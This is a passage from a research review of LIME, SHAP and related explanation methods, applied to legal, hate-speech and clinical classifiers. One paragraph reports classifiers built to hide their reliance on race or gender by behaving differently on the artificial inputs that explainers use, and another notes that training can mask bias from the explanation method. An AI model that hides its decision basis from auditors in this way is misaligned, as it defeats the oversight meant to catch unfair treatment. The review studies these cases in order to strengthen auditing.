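| Sufficiency, top 1% of tokens | 0.129 | 0.160 |
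| Sufficiency, top 10% of tokens | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The penalty made no clear difference to fairness or accuracy, but sufficiency got worse with every seed. El Kacemi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same words paired at random, so that the pairs were no longer opposites. The results were similar, with sufficiency worsening from 0.123 to 0.162 for the top 5% of tokens. The effect therefore had little to do with the theory about warmth and competence, and probably comes from pushing pairs of words apart.

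El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the explanations less faithful, but their test may mostly measure how the model responds to a nearly blank text. Without the penalty, showing the model about 50 of the 512 tokens brought its output no closer to the original than showing it five, so the words SHAP chose seem to have made very little difference. The penalty could have changed the model's response to such a text without affecting the quality of the explanations. Repeating the test with randomly chosen words would help to settle this.

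SHAP's selections may have been poor because the researchers, to save time, used only 128 altered copies of each text, which is too few to estimate 512 separate scores reliably. Integrated Gradients, a second explanation method, doesn't need these copies and also had worse sufficiency after the penalty. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but Integrated Gradients has the same problem with nearly blank texts.

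*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, a 2024 study by Stephanie Brandl, Emanuele Bugliarello and Ilias Chalkidis, used cases from the same court. As El Kacemi and colleagues describe it, the study compared cases against Eastern European states with cases against other states, and tried five methods of making classifiers fairer. None of the methods consistently made them fairer. Scores on the study's own sufficiency measure, on which higher is better, hardly differed between classifiers. The ordinary classifier scored 77.4, and the others scored between 77.0 and 78.8.

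Both studies support El Kacemi and colleagues' advice to measure fairness directly. Neither study reliably improved fairness, so they don't show that explanations would fail to reflect a real improvement. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with a method that does change fairness.

### Is a word's weight a legal reason?

A legal reason connects a fact to a rule. In the tax appeal, the court asked whether the company regularly made such payments in a way that affected salaries, whether Philips had expected the money, and whether paying it helped the business. It answered no to all three questions, so the payment wasn't deductible. Another company can compare its own situation with this reasoning and argue that its case is different.

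A score for a word doesn't support that kind of argument. The word "practice" is central to the judgment. The leather company had no practice of paying gratuities, whereas the employers in the two English cases the company relied on had one. LIME would give all these uses of the word one score, and even a method that scored them separately wouldn't show that the company lost because the practice was missing.

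LIME and SHAP scores also don't show how the conditions combine. The court's test appears to have been met if the answer to any one of the three questions was yes. A lawyer would need to know this, because a client who met only one condition would have a good case under this rule but a hopeless one if all three were required. As with the toy classifier, the scores could look the same under both rules.

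Santosh and colleagues' legal experts said that the same sentence could support or oppose an outcome depending on how the court interpreted it, so the researchers let them read the whole judgment. If trained lawyers need the court's reasoning to tell which outcome a fact supports, a plus or minus sign beside it can't replace that reasoning.

The usual reply is that LIME and SHAP are tools for auditing a model and shouldn't be expected to justify a judgment. An auditor wants to know whether a classifier relies on the year, the state or the name of the lower court. A list of statistical cues is more useful for this than a well-argued opinion, which could hide them.

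This reply is convincing for the Brazilian study, where LIME found "SP" and "2015". It doesn't fit studies that judge an explanation by how closely it matches the passages lawyers would choose, because an auditor looking for a bad cue would want a method that highlights the cue even when no lawyer would.

Auditing also requires explanation methods that are hard to manipulate. Rawal and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with classifiers that secretly based their decisions on race or gender. The classifiers behaved differently on artificial inputs so that LIME and SHAP would not reveal this. In nine of ten experiments, LIME or SHAP ranked the hidden characteristic first in at most 5% of explanations. Rule of Thumb ranked it first in at least 89% of explanations in every experiment, because it uses only the classifier's outputs for real cases.

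However, like conditional SHAP, Rule of Thumb can give a high score to something the classifier doesn't use. For example, the applicant's nationality might help predict the output only because applicants from some countries complain more often about prison conditions. An auditor who can run the classifier could check this by changing only the nationality in the text, as Santosh and colleagues did with the names of courts.

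## Hate-speech classification

Changing a name in a text and rerunning the classifier is also a common test for hate-speech classifiers, because many of them respond to a group's name whatever the post says about the group. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) defines hate speech as abusive language that attacks a protected or identifiable social group. Some classifiers have a separate class for posts that are offensive but not hate speech. Others use the wider label "toxic", which also covers threats and personal insults.

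### Group names and slurs

Researchers often collect hateful posts by searching for slurs and insults. In the resulting datasets, some group names appear mostly in attacks. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models*, counted such names in 34,220 tweets. The word "gay" appeared in 0.39% of the hateful tweets and 0.13% of the others. These percentages imply that about 85% of the roughly 100 tweets containing the word were labelled hateful, compared with 66% of all the tweets. A classifier can gain accuracy on this data by treating "gay" as a sign of hate, and may then give "I am gay" too high a hate score.

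A slur is better evidence of hate than a group name, but a post that contains one isn't always hateful. Mathew, Saha and colleagues point out in *HateXplain* (2020) that some African Americans use a form of the n-word in everyday conversation online. People also repeat slurs when they report abuse.

Wang and colleagues list earlier studies in which classifiers gave different labels to posts that were identical except for the group they were about, or were biased against African-American English. One of these studies found similar bias in large language models.

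### Strong words at the top of the chart

Singh and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC assessed a classifier that another team there had built. It was 88% accurate. For one tweet, LIME showed that "filthy" and "sick" counted towards hate, while "vote" and "liberals" counted against it. A SHAP summary of the hateful tweets put profanities at the top. Singh and colleagues conclude that strong language drives the predictions, and suggest that charts like these could help social media companies automate part of their moderation.

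The conclusion is probably correct, but a program that only looked up words in a list of obscenities would produce much the same chart. Singh and colleagues also wanted to know whether the classifier could tell "I am gay" from an attack that uses the same word. A list of top words can't show whether it can, because it doesn't compare the word's effect in different sentences.

Another of their tests did make such a comparison. They wrote harmless sentences, such as "I am a Christian person, ask me anything", and swapped the religion. The average probability of hate was 15.6% for the sentences about Islam and 11.2% for those about Christianity. A SHAP summary plot could easily fail to show this difference, because it usually ranks words by their average score over all the texts, and only about one comment in 800 referred to Islam. A word that rare will hardly ever reach the top, however strongly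 it affects the classifier's output.

Nandini and Schmid (2023), in *Explaining Hate Speech Classification with Model-Agnostic Methods*, trained the language model BERT on 1,430 tweets from each of three classes: hateful, offensive and neither. The model was 82.6% accurate. For one tweet, LIME gave scores of 0.50 and 0.49 to two profanities and 0.35 to a slur for Native Americans. A person checked the explanations, and Nandini and Schmid judge that the system predicts and explains well.

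They also report that the classifier nearly always chose "hate" for tweets they identified as racist by words such as racial slurs, "black" and "white". Because "black" and "white" are ordinary words, this could equally be a sign of bias. Of 50 sampled tweets that were neither hateful nor offensive, the classifier labelled seven as hateful.

Nandini and Schmid removed pronouns from the tweets before training, so their classifier never received the word "you". Yet they also report that pronouns mattered, with "you are" followed by a slur leading to "hate" and less direct wording leading to "offensive". They probably noticed this pattern while reading the original tweets. People who read a chart of strong words alongside the post can easily credit the classifier with their own understanding of the sentence.

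### HateXplain

Mathew and colleagues created a dataset, also called HateXplain, that allows a more systematic check. It was the first hate-speech benchmark in which people marked the words behind their labels. It has 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network with little moderation. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. The researchers excluded from their analysis 919 posts that received three different labels. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three annotators also highlighted the words that justified their label. They highlighted about 5.5 words on average, in posts of about 23 words.

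Gab supplied 88% of the hateful posts and Twitter supplied 74% of the normal ones, so a classifier could gain accuracy by learning how people write on each site. The annotators' rationales wouldn't include those cues.

Mathew and colleagues trained several classifiers and explained them with LIME, taking the five highest-scoring words as the explanation. In the table, CNN-GRU and BiRNN are older kinds of neural network. "Attention" means the network learns a weight for each word, and "rationales" means the researchers trained it to put those weights on the words people had marked. The middle three columns measure plausibility, and comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after deleting the five words.

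| Classifier | Accuracy | Intersection over union, F1 | Token F1 | Area under precision-recall curve | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU | 0.627 | 0.167 | 0.385 | 0.648 | 0.316 |
| BiRNN | 0.595 | 0.162 | 0.361 | 0.605 | 0.421 |
| BiRNN, attention | 0.621 | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.650 | 0.308 |
| BiRNN, rationales | 0.629 | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.685 | 0.343 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.436 |
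| BERT, rationales | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 |

They conclude that classifiers with high accuracy don't necessarily score well on explanation. The LIME results only partly support this. The two BERT models were the most accurate and did worst on intersection over union, but best on the other two plausibility measures. Intersection over union is also strict, because an overlap of 0.5 or less earns no credit.

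Explanations taken from the networks' attention weights scored better than those from LIME. With attention weights, the BiRNN trained on rationales had an area of 0.841, compared with 0.778 for the more accurate standard BERT. But the researchers had trained the BiRNN to put its weights on the marked words, so its high score is not surprising.

LIME's areas are well above the roughly 0.23 expected from a random order, but in the LIME-LLM comparison, LIME ranked the marked words in HateXplain posts worse than chance. The two studies used different measures and probably different settings, but their results give very different impressions of LIME.

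An explanation can also easily overlap with the annotators' rationales without showing what the classifier relied on. The three most common content words in the hateful rationales, two of them slurs, appear in 30% of the hateful posts, so an explanation that always picked out the slur would often agree with the annotators. Overlap also does not mean that the label is right. For a post that denied the Holocaust and wished that Hitler had killed all Jews, LIME highlighted several of the words the annotator had marked, but BERT had labelled the post "offensive" instead of "hateful".

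### When annotators mark different words

These scores treat the marked words as the correct answer, but people often disagree about which words to mark. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For HateXplain, alpha was 0.42 for labels, where Mathew and colleagues had reported 0.46, and 0.49 for marked words. For a set of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments about politicians, which two experts annotated, alpha was 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for marked words.

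One HateXplain post calls people who support "illegal immigration" and "islamic culture refugees" idiots, progressives and globalists. Two annotators labelled it hateful and marked words like "illegal", "islamic" and "globalists", but not "idiot". The third labelled it offensive and also marked "idiot" and "refugees". A majority vote drops "idiot", the plainest insult in the post, so an explanation that highlighted it would score lower.

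In HateXplain, the words that two annotators marked had an average overlap of 0.35, measured as intersection over union. This is below the threshold for a match, so one annotator's rationale would often fail as an explanation when judged against another's.

A softer measure weights each word by how many annotators marked it. Muscato and colleagues scored about ten versions of their classifiers against both these weights and the majority's words, meaning those that most annotators had marked, and the ranking often changed. They trained one version on the majority's words and another on the words that any annotator had marked. The second version matched the majority's words slightly better, with a token F1 of 0.534 against 0.504. On the softer measure, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.239, compared with 0.745 for the first.

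Across all versions on HateXplain, the correlation between intersection over union and that area was 0.01. Part of this may reflect how the measures work rather than disagreement between people, because intersection over union needs a fixed list of words and the area uses the full ranking. The average difference between the two kinds of score wasn't statistically significant on HateXplain either. The explanations came from attention weights, not LIME or SHAP, but anyone who uses human rationales to rank explanation methods has to choose between the same measures.

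### Training on human rationales

Some researchers train the classifier on rationales. When Mathew and colleagues did this with BERT, its accuracy rose slightly and its bias fell. They measured bias partly by how often the classifier ranked an abusive post that didn't mention a given group as more abusive than a normal post that did. Their combined score for this, which gives extra weight to the groups with the worst results, rose from 0.709 to 0.745. A similar score for distinguishing abusive from normal posts about the same group rose from 0.762 to 0.807.

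But the LIME explanations became slightly less like the human ones (last two rows of the table). Someone who chose between the two BERT models by plausibility would have picked the more biased one. The differences are small and come from a single split of the data, so they may not hold on other data.

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, trained a classifier on the full posts and also rewarded it for giving the right label to the marked words alone and for scoring those words above random selections from the same post. They then varied the weight of this extra goal to see how much it reduced accuracy. The changes below are in percentage points and are for HateXplain without its offensive posts. Plausibility is the area under the precision-recall curve for LIME's scores.

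| Classifier | Change in plausibility | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| BERT-Mini | +2.5 | −0.8 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | +7.0 | −9.4 |

The results were similar with SHAP. For the language models, both the gain and the loss of accuracy were small, while the simple classifier lost a lot of accuracy. The two language models' explanations also did better on sufficiency, which measures whether the highlighted words alone are enough for the prediction. This is weak evidence that the explanations became more faithful, because the training had taught the classifiers to respond to short lists of marked words, and the sufficiency test uses very similar input.

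Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody should train for plausibility, because it may produce a system that persuades users with reasons it didn't use. Resck and colleagues reply that they change the classifier's own reasoning and leave LIME and SHAP alone, so a more plausible explanation can still be faithful. That is a fair answer to the charge of deception, but training for plausibility still makes explanations less useful as a warning sign. An odd word in an explanation can reveal a fault, and a classifier that has learned to favour the expected words may show fewer odd ones without having fewer faults.

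### Counter speech and a user test

Counter speech is a reply that opposes a hateful message, for example by correcting a false claim or making fun of it. It often repeats the vocabulary of the post it answers, so it is easy to mistake for hate. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) trained BERT to recognise counter speech in two collections, with an accuracy of 72.7% on YouTube comments and 86.2% on Twitter replies. About 85% of the Twitter replies were counter speech, so labelling every reply as counter speech would have been right about 85% of the time.

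One study compared LIME with Integrated Gradients and GlobEnc, an attention-based method. For each text, it removed the four highest-scoring words or word parts in turn and recorded how the prediction changed. Removing LIME's choices lowered the prediction most consistently, but the median change was close to zero for all three methods. On the Twitter replies, the median correlation between a score and the resulting change was −0.54 for LIME, −0.39 for GlobEnc and −0.16 for Integrated Gradients (more negative is better). These Twitter figures come from only 55 replies, and deletion tests favour LIME because it also computes its scores by removing words.

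Böck and colleagues asked people to guess the classifier's prediction for five YouTube comments, first from the text alone and then with each explanation.

| What participants saw | Average confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Text only | 3.6 |
| Text and GlobEnc | 3.5 |
| Text and LIME | 3.0 |
| Text and Integrated Gradients | 2.7 |

All three explanations improved people's guesses about the classifier by at least 12.9%, but none raised their confidence. Integrated Gradients improved the guesses most but left people least confident. Böck and colleagues call this unexpected. One possible reason is that people assume the classifier will label a comment as they would, and a chart of oddly chosen words makes them doubt this. If so, the drop in confidence may be a good thing.

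Some of the improvement could come from rereading the same five comments, because participants always saw the text without explanations before they saw it with them. The classifier had labelled all five comments correctly, so the test can't show whether explanations help people anticipate its mistakes.

In a separate task, participants rated the explanations for five other comments. LIME had the highest average on all five criteria, including trustworthiness and helpfulness, although a different method had helped participants most in the other task. LIME's averages were between 2.7 and 3.4 out of 5. Each method appeared in its own original design, so participants may partly have been rating the graphics.

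### Finding biased predictions

Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations can expose a classifier's reliance on group names. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify online comments from two collections, and asked three newer models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) whether each comment was toxic. The comments mentioned race, gender or religion. The researchers left out comments with slurs, because a slur can be a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic.

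They measured the bias in a single prediction by swapping the group:

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the class the model chose for comment $x$, $g$ is the group the comment mentions, $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment about group $g'$. They call the result individual unfairness. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 0.80 probability of being toxic. If the probability is 0.60 when the comment is about Christians and 0.70 when it is about Jews, individual unfairness is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15.

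They then computed explanations with 16 variants of common methods, including KernelSHAP but not LIME. For each comment, they took the largest absolute score on any group word and checked whether comments with larger scores also had higher individual unfairness. The table gives this correlation for comments about race, next to comprehensiveness. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change in the output.

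| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: correlation with bias | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |
| Attention weights | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, size only | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
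| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The best methods helped identify biased predictions. When Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the largest gradient scores on group words, the average individual unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in that half and 0.09 in the other. Asking a language model to judge whether a prediction was biased worked much worse. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions, and those were less biased than the rest.

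KernelSHAP ranked 13th of the 15 methods tested on BERT and tied for last on Qwen3-4B. These low ranks may reflect its settings more than Shapley values themselves. Occlusion runs the model about once per word and took 0.33 seconds per comment on BERT. KernelSHAP, which runs the model on altered copies of the comment, took 0.14 seconds, so it probably used fewer copies than the comment had words, which is too few for reliable scores. It might rank higher with more copies.

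Occlusion also succeeds partly because it resembles the bias measure. Occlusion removes the group word and the bias measure replaces it, so both show how the output responds to a change in the same word.

The methods that were best at finding bias were not necessarily the most faithful. Occlusion with the signs ignored was the best method for finding bias in BERT but had almost the lowest comprehensiveness. Across all 15 methods, the correlation between success at finding bias and comprehensiveness works out at about 0.2 for BERT and 0.5 for Qwen3-4B, but with so few methods neither is clearly different from zero. Wang and colleagues explain that comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all the words and on what happens when words are removed, whereas their bias measure depends only on the group words and on what happens when they are replaced with others. An explanation can do well on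 one measure and poorly on the other, so they advise against using faithfulness scores to choose a method for fairness work.

Explanations failed as a way to choose the fairer model. Wang and colleagues made seven versions of each trained model and four of each prompted one, most using a technique for reducing bias. They ranked the versions by their average explanation score on group words and compared this ranking with the versions' individual unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on a few hundred comments. For the prompted models, the direct measurement ranked the versions perfectly. A likely reason the explanations failed is that techniques for reducing bias also change the scale of the scores, so 0.2 in one version doesn't mean the same as 0.2 in another.

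Explanations did help reduce bias during training. The researchers added a penalty to BERT's training whenever the explanation gave weight to words for groups of people. BERT missed different shares of the toxic comments about black people and about white people, and using Integrated Gradients as the explanation cut this gap from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points. But accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%, and the gap in false alarms between the two groups rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points.

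Ordinary techniques for reducing unfairness involve similar trade-offs. Training on extra copies of the comments in which the groups mentioned were swapped cut BERT's individual unfairness on race from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but raised the gap between groups in missed toxic comments from 10.0 to 18.5. The experiment did not use KernelSHAP, because it is hard to build into training.

A penalty of this kind could remove signs of bias from a model's explanations without removing the bias itself. Wang and colleagues tested whether explanation methods could still detect biased predictions after training. Occlusion and methods based on gradient size detected them. Attention weights did much worse, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Auditors should therefore avoid checking a model with the explanation method its developer used to train it.

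In a small test, annotators rated how much predictions on 48 comments seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with measured bias at 0.43 when they saw unsigned occlusion scores, 0.34 with signed ones, and 0.25 with KernelSHAP. The correlation was only 0.12 with the explanations they found easiest to understand, which came from a version of the gradient method.

This evidence supports using attributions to sort one model's predictions for closer inspection, but it gives weaker support for using LIME and SHAP, since LIME wasn't tested and KernelSHAP did badly. An auditor with a list of group words may not need an explanation at all, because they can swap the words and measure the bias directly, usually with fewer runs of the model than LIME or SHAP would need.

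Explanations have an advantage when the word list is incomplete. Wang and colleagues looked at scores for only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but measured bias with 222 words for each gender, and the results hardly changed. A full chart can also reveal a word that nobody thought to include in the list.

### Hate that no single word carries

Lists of words are of little use for some posts. In one HateXplain post, a user notes that girls have started joining the Boy Scouts and adds that they had better be there to serve the boys sandwiches, "like real women". The post contains no slur or profanity, and its words are harmless on their own. The contempt comes from combining them with a stereotype that the reader must already know.

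Muscato and colleagues showed this post to five people, along with the words their model had highlighted: "joining", "boyscouts", "better", "be", "bring", "real" and "women". They asked how much sense the highlights made, and the five people gave scores of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of 5. The highlights left out "sandwiches", although the joke depends on it. Adding that word would help only a little, because a reader would still have to work out what sandwiches have to do with women.

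LIME and SHAP explanations would have the same problem even if the classifier detected the joke by responding only to "sandwiches" and "women" together. The chart would split the credit between them, as it did for the toy classifier that needed two words. A moderator would see two ordinary words with moderate scores and might reasonably conclude that the classifier had made a mistake.

Tests based on HateXplain probably understate this problem, because Mathew and colleagues collected only posts that contained words from a list. They also note that their classifiers had no access to the author's profile or earlier posts. Sometimes that context decides whether a post is hateful, as when members of a group use a slur among themselves. LIME and SHAP can only divide the prediction among the words the classifier received, so their scores can't show that the deciding context was missing.

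## What clinicians, lawyers and moderators do with explanations

A doctor, lawyer or moderator who sees a LIME or SHAP chart may like it, understand the classifier better, trust the classifier more, or make a better decision. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

- **Liking** is whether people find an explanation clear, sensible or helpful. Researchers measure it with ratings.
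- **Understanding** is whether people know how the model behaves. One test is to have them guess its output.
- **Trust** is an attitude towards the model, usually measured with a questionnaire. It differs from reliance, which is how far people change their own answer after seeing the model's.
- **Better decisions** are more accurate or faster ones.

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Of the 18,254 papers that Suh and colleagues found, only 253 used terms like "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. Sixteen of those were off topic, and 109 of the remaining 237 hadn't tested their explanations on anyone. The other 128 varied in quality. Thirteen didn't give the number of participants, and many recruited students although the intended users were doctors, pilots or other experts. Many asked little more than whether people thought the method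 was explainable.

Controlled experiments are even rarer, and most of those described below concern medical tasks other than dementia detection. They mainly tested heatmaps or written explanations, so they are indirect evidence about LIME and SHAP.

### Ratings of SHAP charts

Clinicians tend to like SHAP charts. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a qualitative study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, many participants felt the charts matched their clinical experience. One said they would have expected the top input, a blood marker called NT-proBNP, to matter most, but this comment shows only that the chart was plausible. Another admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", although a short explanation cleared up most of the confusion.

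*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* showed 12 cardiologists reports on heartbeat recordings that combined SHAP scores with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls this "a strong validation", but the survey didn't compare the reports with predictions alone or test the cardiologists' diagnoses. In a similar survey in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave the SHAP charts average ratings of 3.60 to 4.60 out of 5, but the paper warns that this isn't evidence of clinical benefit.

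*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* asked clinicians about a decision-support tool with and without explanations. On questions about satisfaction and trust, 57% to 74% of the answers were already positive without explanations, and adding them made no significant difference to satisfaction, trust or understanding. If the researchers had asked only about the version with explanations, they could easily have attributed the positive answers to the explanations.

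People's ratings of an explanation may also reflect its format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart, so participants probably just preferred text.

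*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a larger experiment that randomly assigned 118 non-experts to one of three kinds of image explanation. Counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change to get a different prediction, beat LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

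### Accuracy with and without explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

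The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also got heatmaps of the X-rays. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density, that could have alerted the clinicians to the bias.

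Two smaller studies also separated the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. In one, described in the imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI help, then with a prediction, then with both a prediction and a heatmap. In the other, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations showed parts of similar images from the training data.

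| Clinicians | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians, standard model | 73.0% correct | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| The same clinicians, biased model | 73.0% correct | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% correct | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 10 ultrasound clinicians | 23.5 days' average error | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

Results were slightly better with explanations in every row, so explanations may have a small benefit. But the difference wasn't statistically significant in the last three rows, and in the first the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap widely. The prediction itself had a much larger effect, whether it improved results or made them worse.

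With explanations, clinicians regained about 2 of the 11 percentage points they had lost with the biased model. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore can't rule out that heatmaps undo more than half of the loss, but it gives no good reason to rely on them for this.

In the husky experiment, LIME did help students spot a bad classifier. But the students knew some machine learning, and relying on snow is an obvious mistake. The clinicians had to notice that a heatmap was highlighting bone, recognise this as a fault in the model, and work out how much to discount its prediction, while diagnosing a sick patient.

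Nicolson and colleagues found that explanations slightly raised clinicians' confidence in their own estimates, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5. Explanations didn't significantly change clinicians' agreement with "I trust the algorithm", which went from 3.30 to 3.00, or how far they moved their estimates towards the model's. The clinicians remained less accurate than the model, whose average error was 9.4 days.

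Individual clinicians varied widely around the averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, with a correlation of −0.74 between their ratings and the change in their error. This is weak evidence because there were only ten clinicians, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit.

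In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants detected 10% of infections with a standard clinical rule and 60% to 62% with AI advice and supporting information. One group saw how much each input had contributed, another saw similar cases, and a third saw figures for the model's overall performance. The third group had no explanation of individual predictions but did about as well as the others, so the improvement probably came from the AI's advice.

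### How a sensible chart can support a wrong prediction

Overreliance means following a model when it is worse than one's own judgement. An explanation can encourage this because wrong predictions often have sensible-looking reasons. For example, a patient with depression may do badly on a memory test. If a classifier wrongly predicts Alzheimer's, SHAP can correctly show that the main reason was the low memory score, which a doctor will recognise as a sign of Alzheimer's.

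The more often wrong predictions also have sensible charts, the less a sensible chart should reassure the doctor. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 patients, and the chart looks sensible for 72 of those 80 and for 16 of the other 20. Of the 88 patients with sensible charts, the classifier is right about 72, or 82%. The doctor's confidence should rise only from 80% to 82%, but a doctor who treats the chart as independent confirmation may become almost certain.

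Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured this effect in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw either a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's judgements without AI.

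| What people saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations had the best results in the first column, but they also significantly increased the losses in the last column, which an explanation that helped people recognise mistakes would have reduced. They raised overall accuracy by persuading people to agree with an AI that was usually right. If the effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, written explanations would do worse than predictions without explanations once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

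For example, the AI labelled a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, and the written explanation noted that its two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma, but some harmless moles are also asymmetrical. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so other written explanations may be less persuasive.

They also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without AI, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone and smallest with written explanations, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed.

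Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the doctors. Part of the reason may be that the doctors were usually wrong without the AI, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower a score. Stronger evidence for their conclusion is that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task. With written explanations, the doctors' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI.

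The timing of the AI's answer also mattered. When doctors saw the answer and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

There is less evidence on SHAP itself. In a thesis on deciding which COVID-19 patients to admit to hospital, Orlowska found that clinicians followed the model's advice 86% of the time, although only half of its predictions were correct. They must therefore have followed at least 36 of every 50 wrong ones. The clinicians rated SHAP as easier to understand and more helpful than the alternative, a decision tree. We can't attribute the 86% to the charts without knowing how often the clinicians would have followed the advice alone. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a published paper from the same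 project, involved only ten clinicians.

People can also rely on a model too little. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected more cases than the dispatchers did, but in a randomised trial its alerts didn't significantly increase the number they recognised. The software didn't explain its alerts, which Hildt suggests may have contributed to the dispatchers' reluctance to act on them. However, it also produced many false alarms, and the trial didn't test whether explanations would have helped.

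### Evidence from dementia, moderation and law

Evaluations of explanations in dementia detection have mostly collected opinions. In *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, Singh, Brima and Levin (2025) trained a neural network on brain scans from 3,253 people and asked six clinicians to comment on three kinds of explanation. The clinicians saw both opportunities and problems. Singh and colleagues call the explanations promising for "enhancing diagnostic efficiency", but comments from six people can't show whether clinicians would diagnose dementia faster or more accurately with the explanations. The expert ratings that Ntampakis and colleagues collected for speech recordings have the same limitation.

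Moderation has a much better experiment. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, recruited 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three conditions:

- The post alone.
- The post and the general policy rule it was supposed to break.
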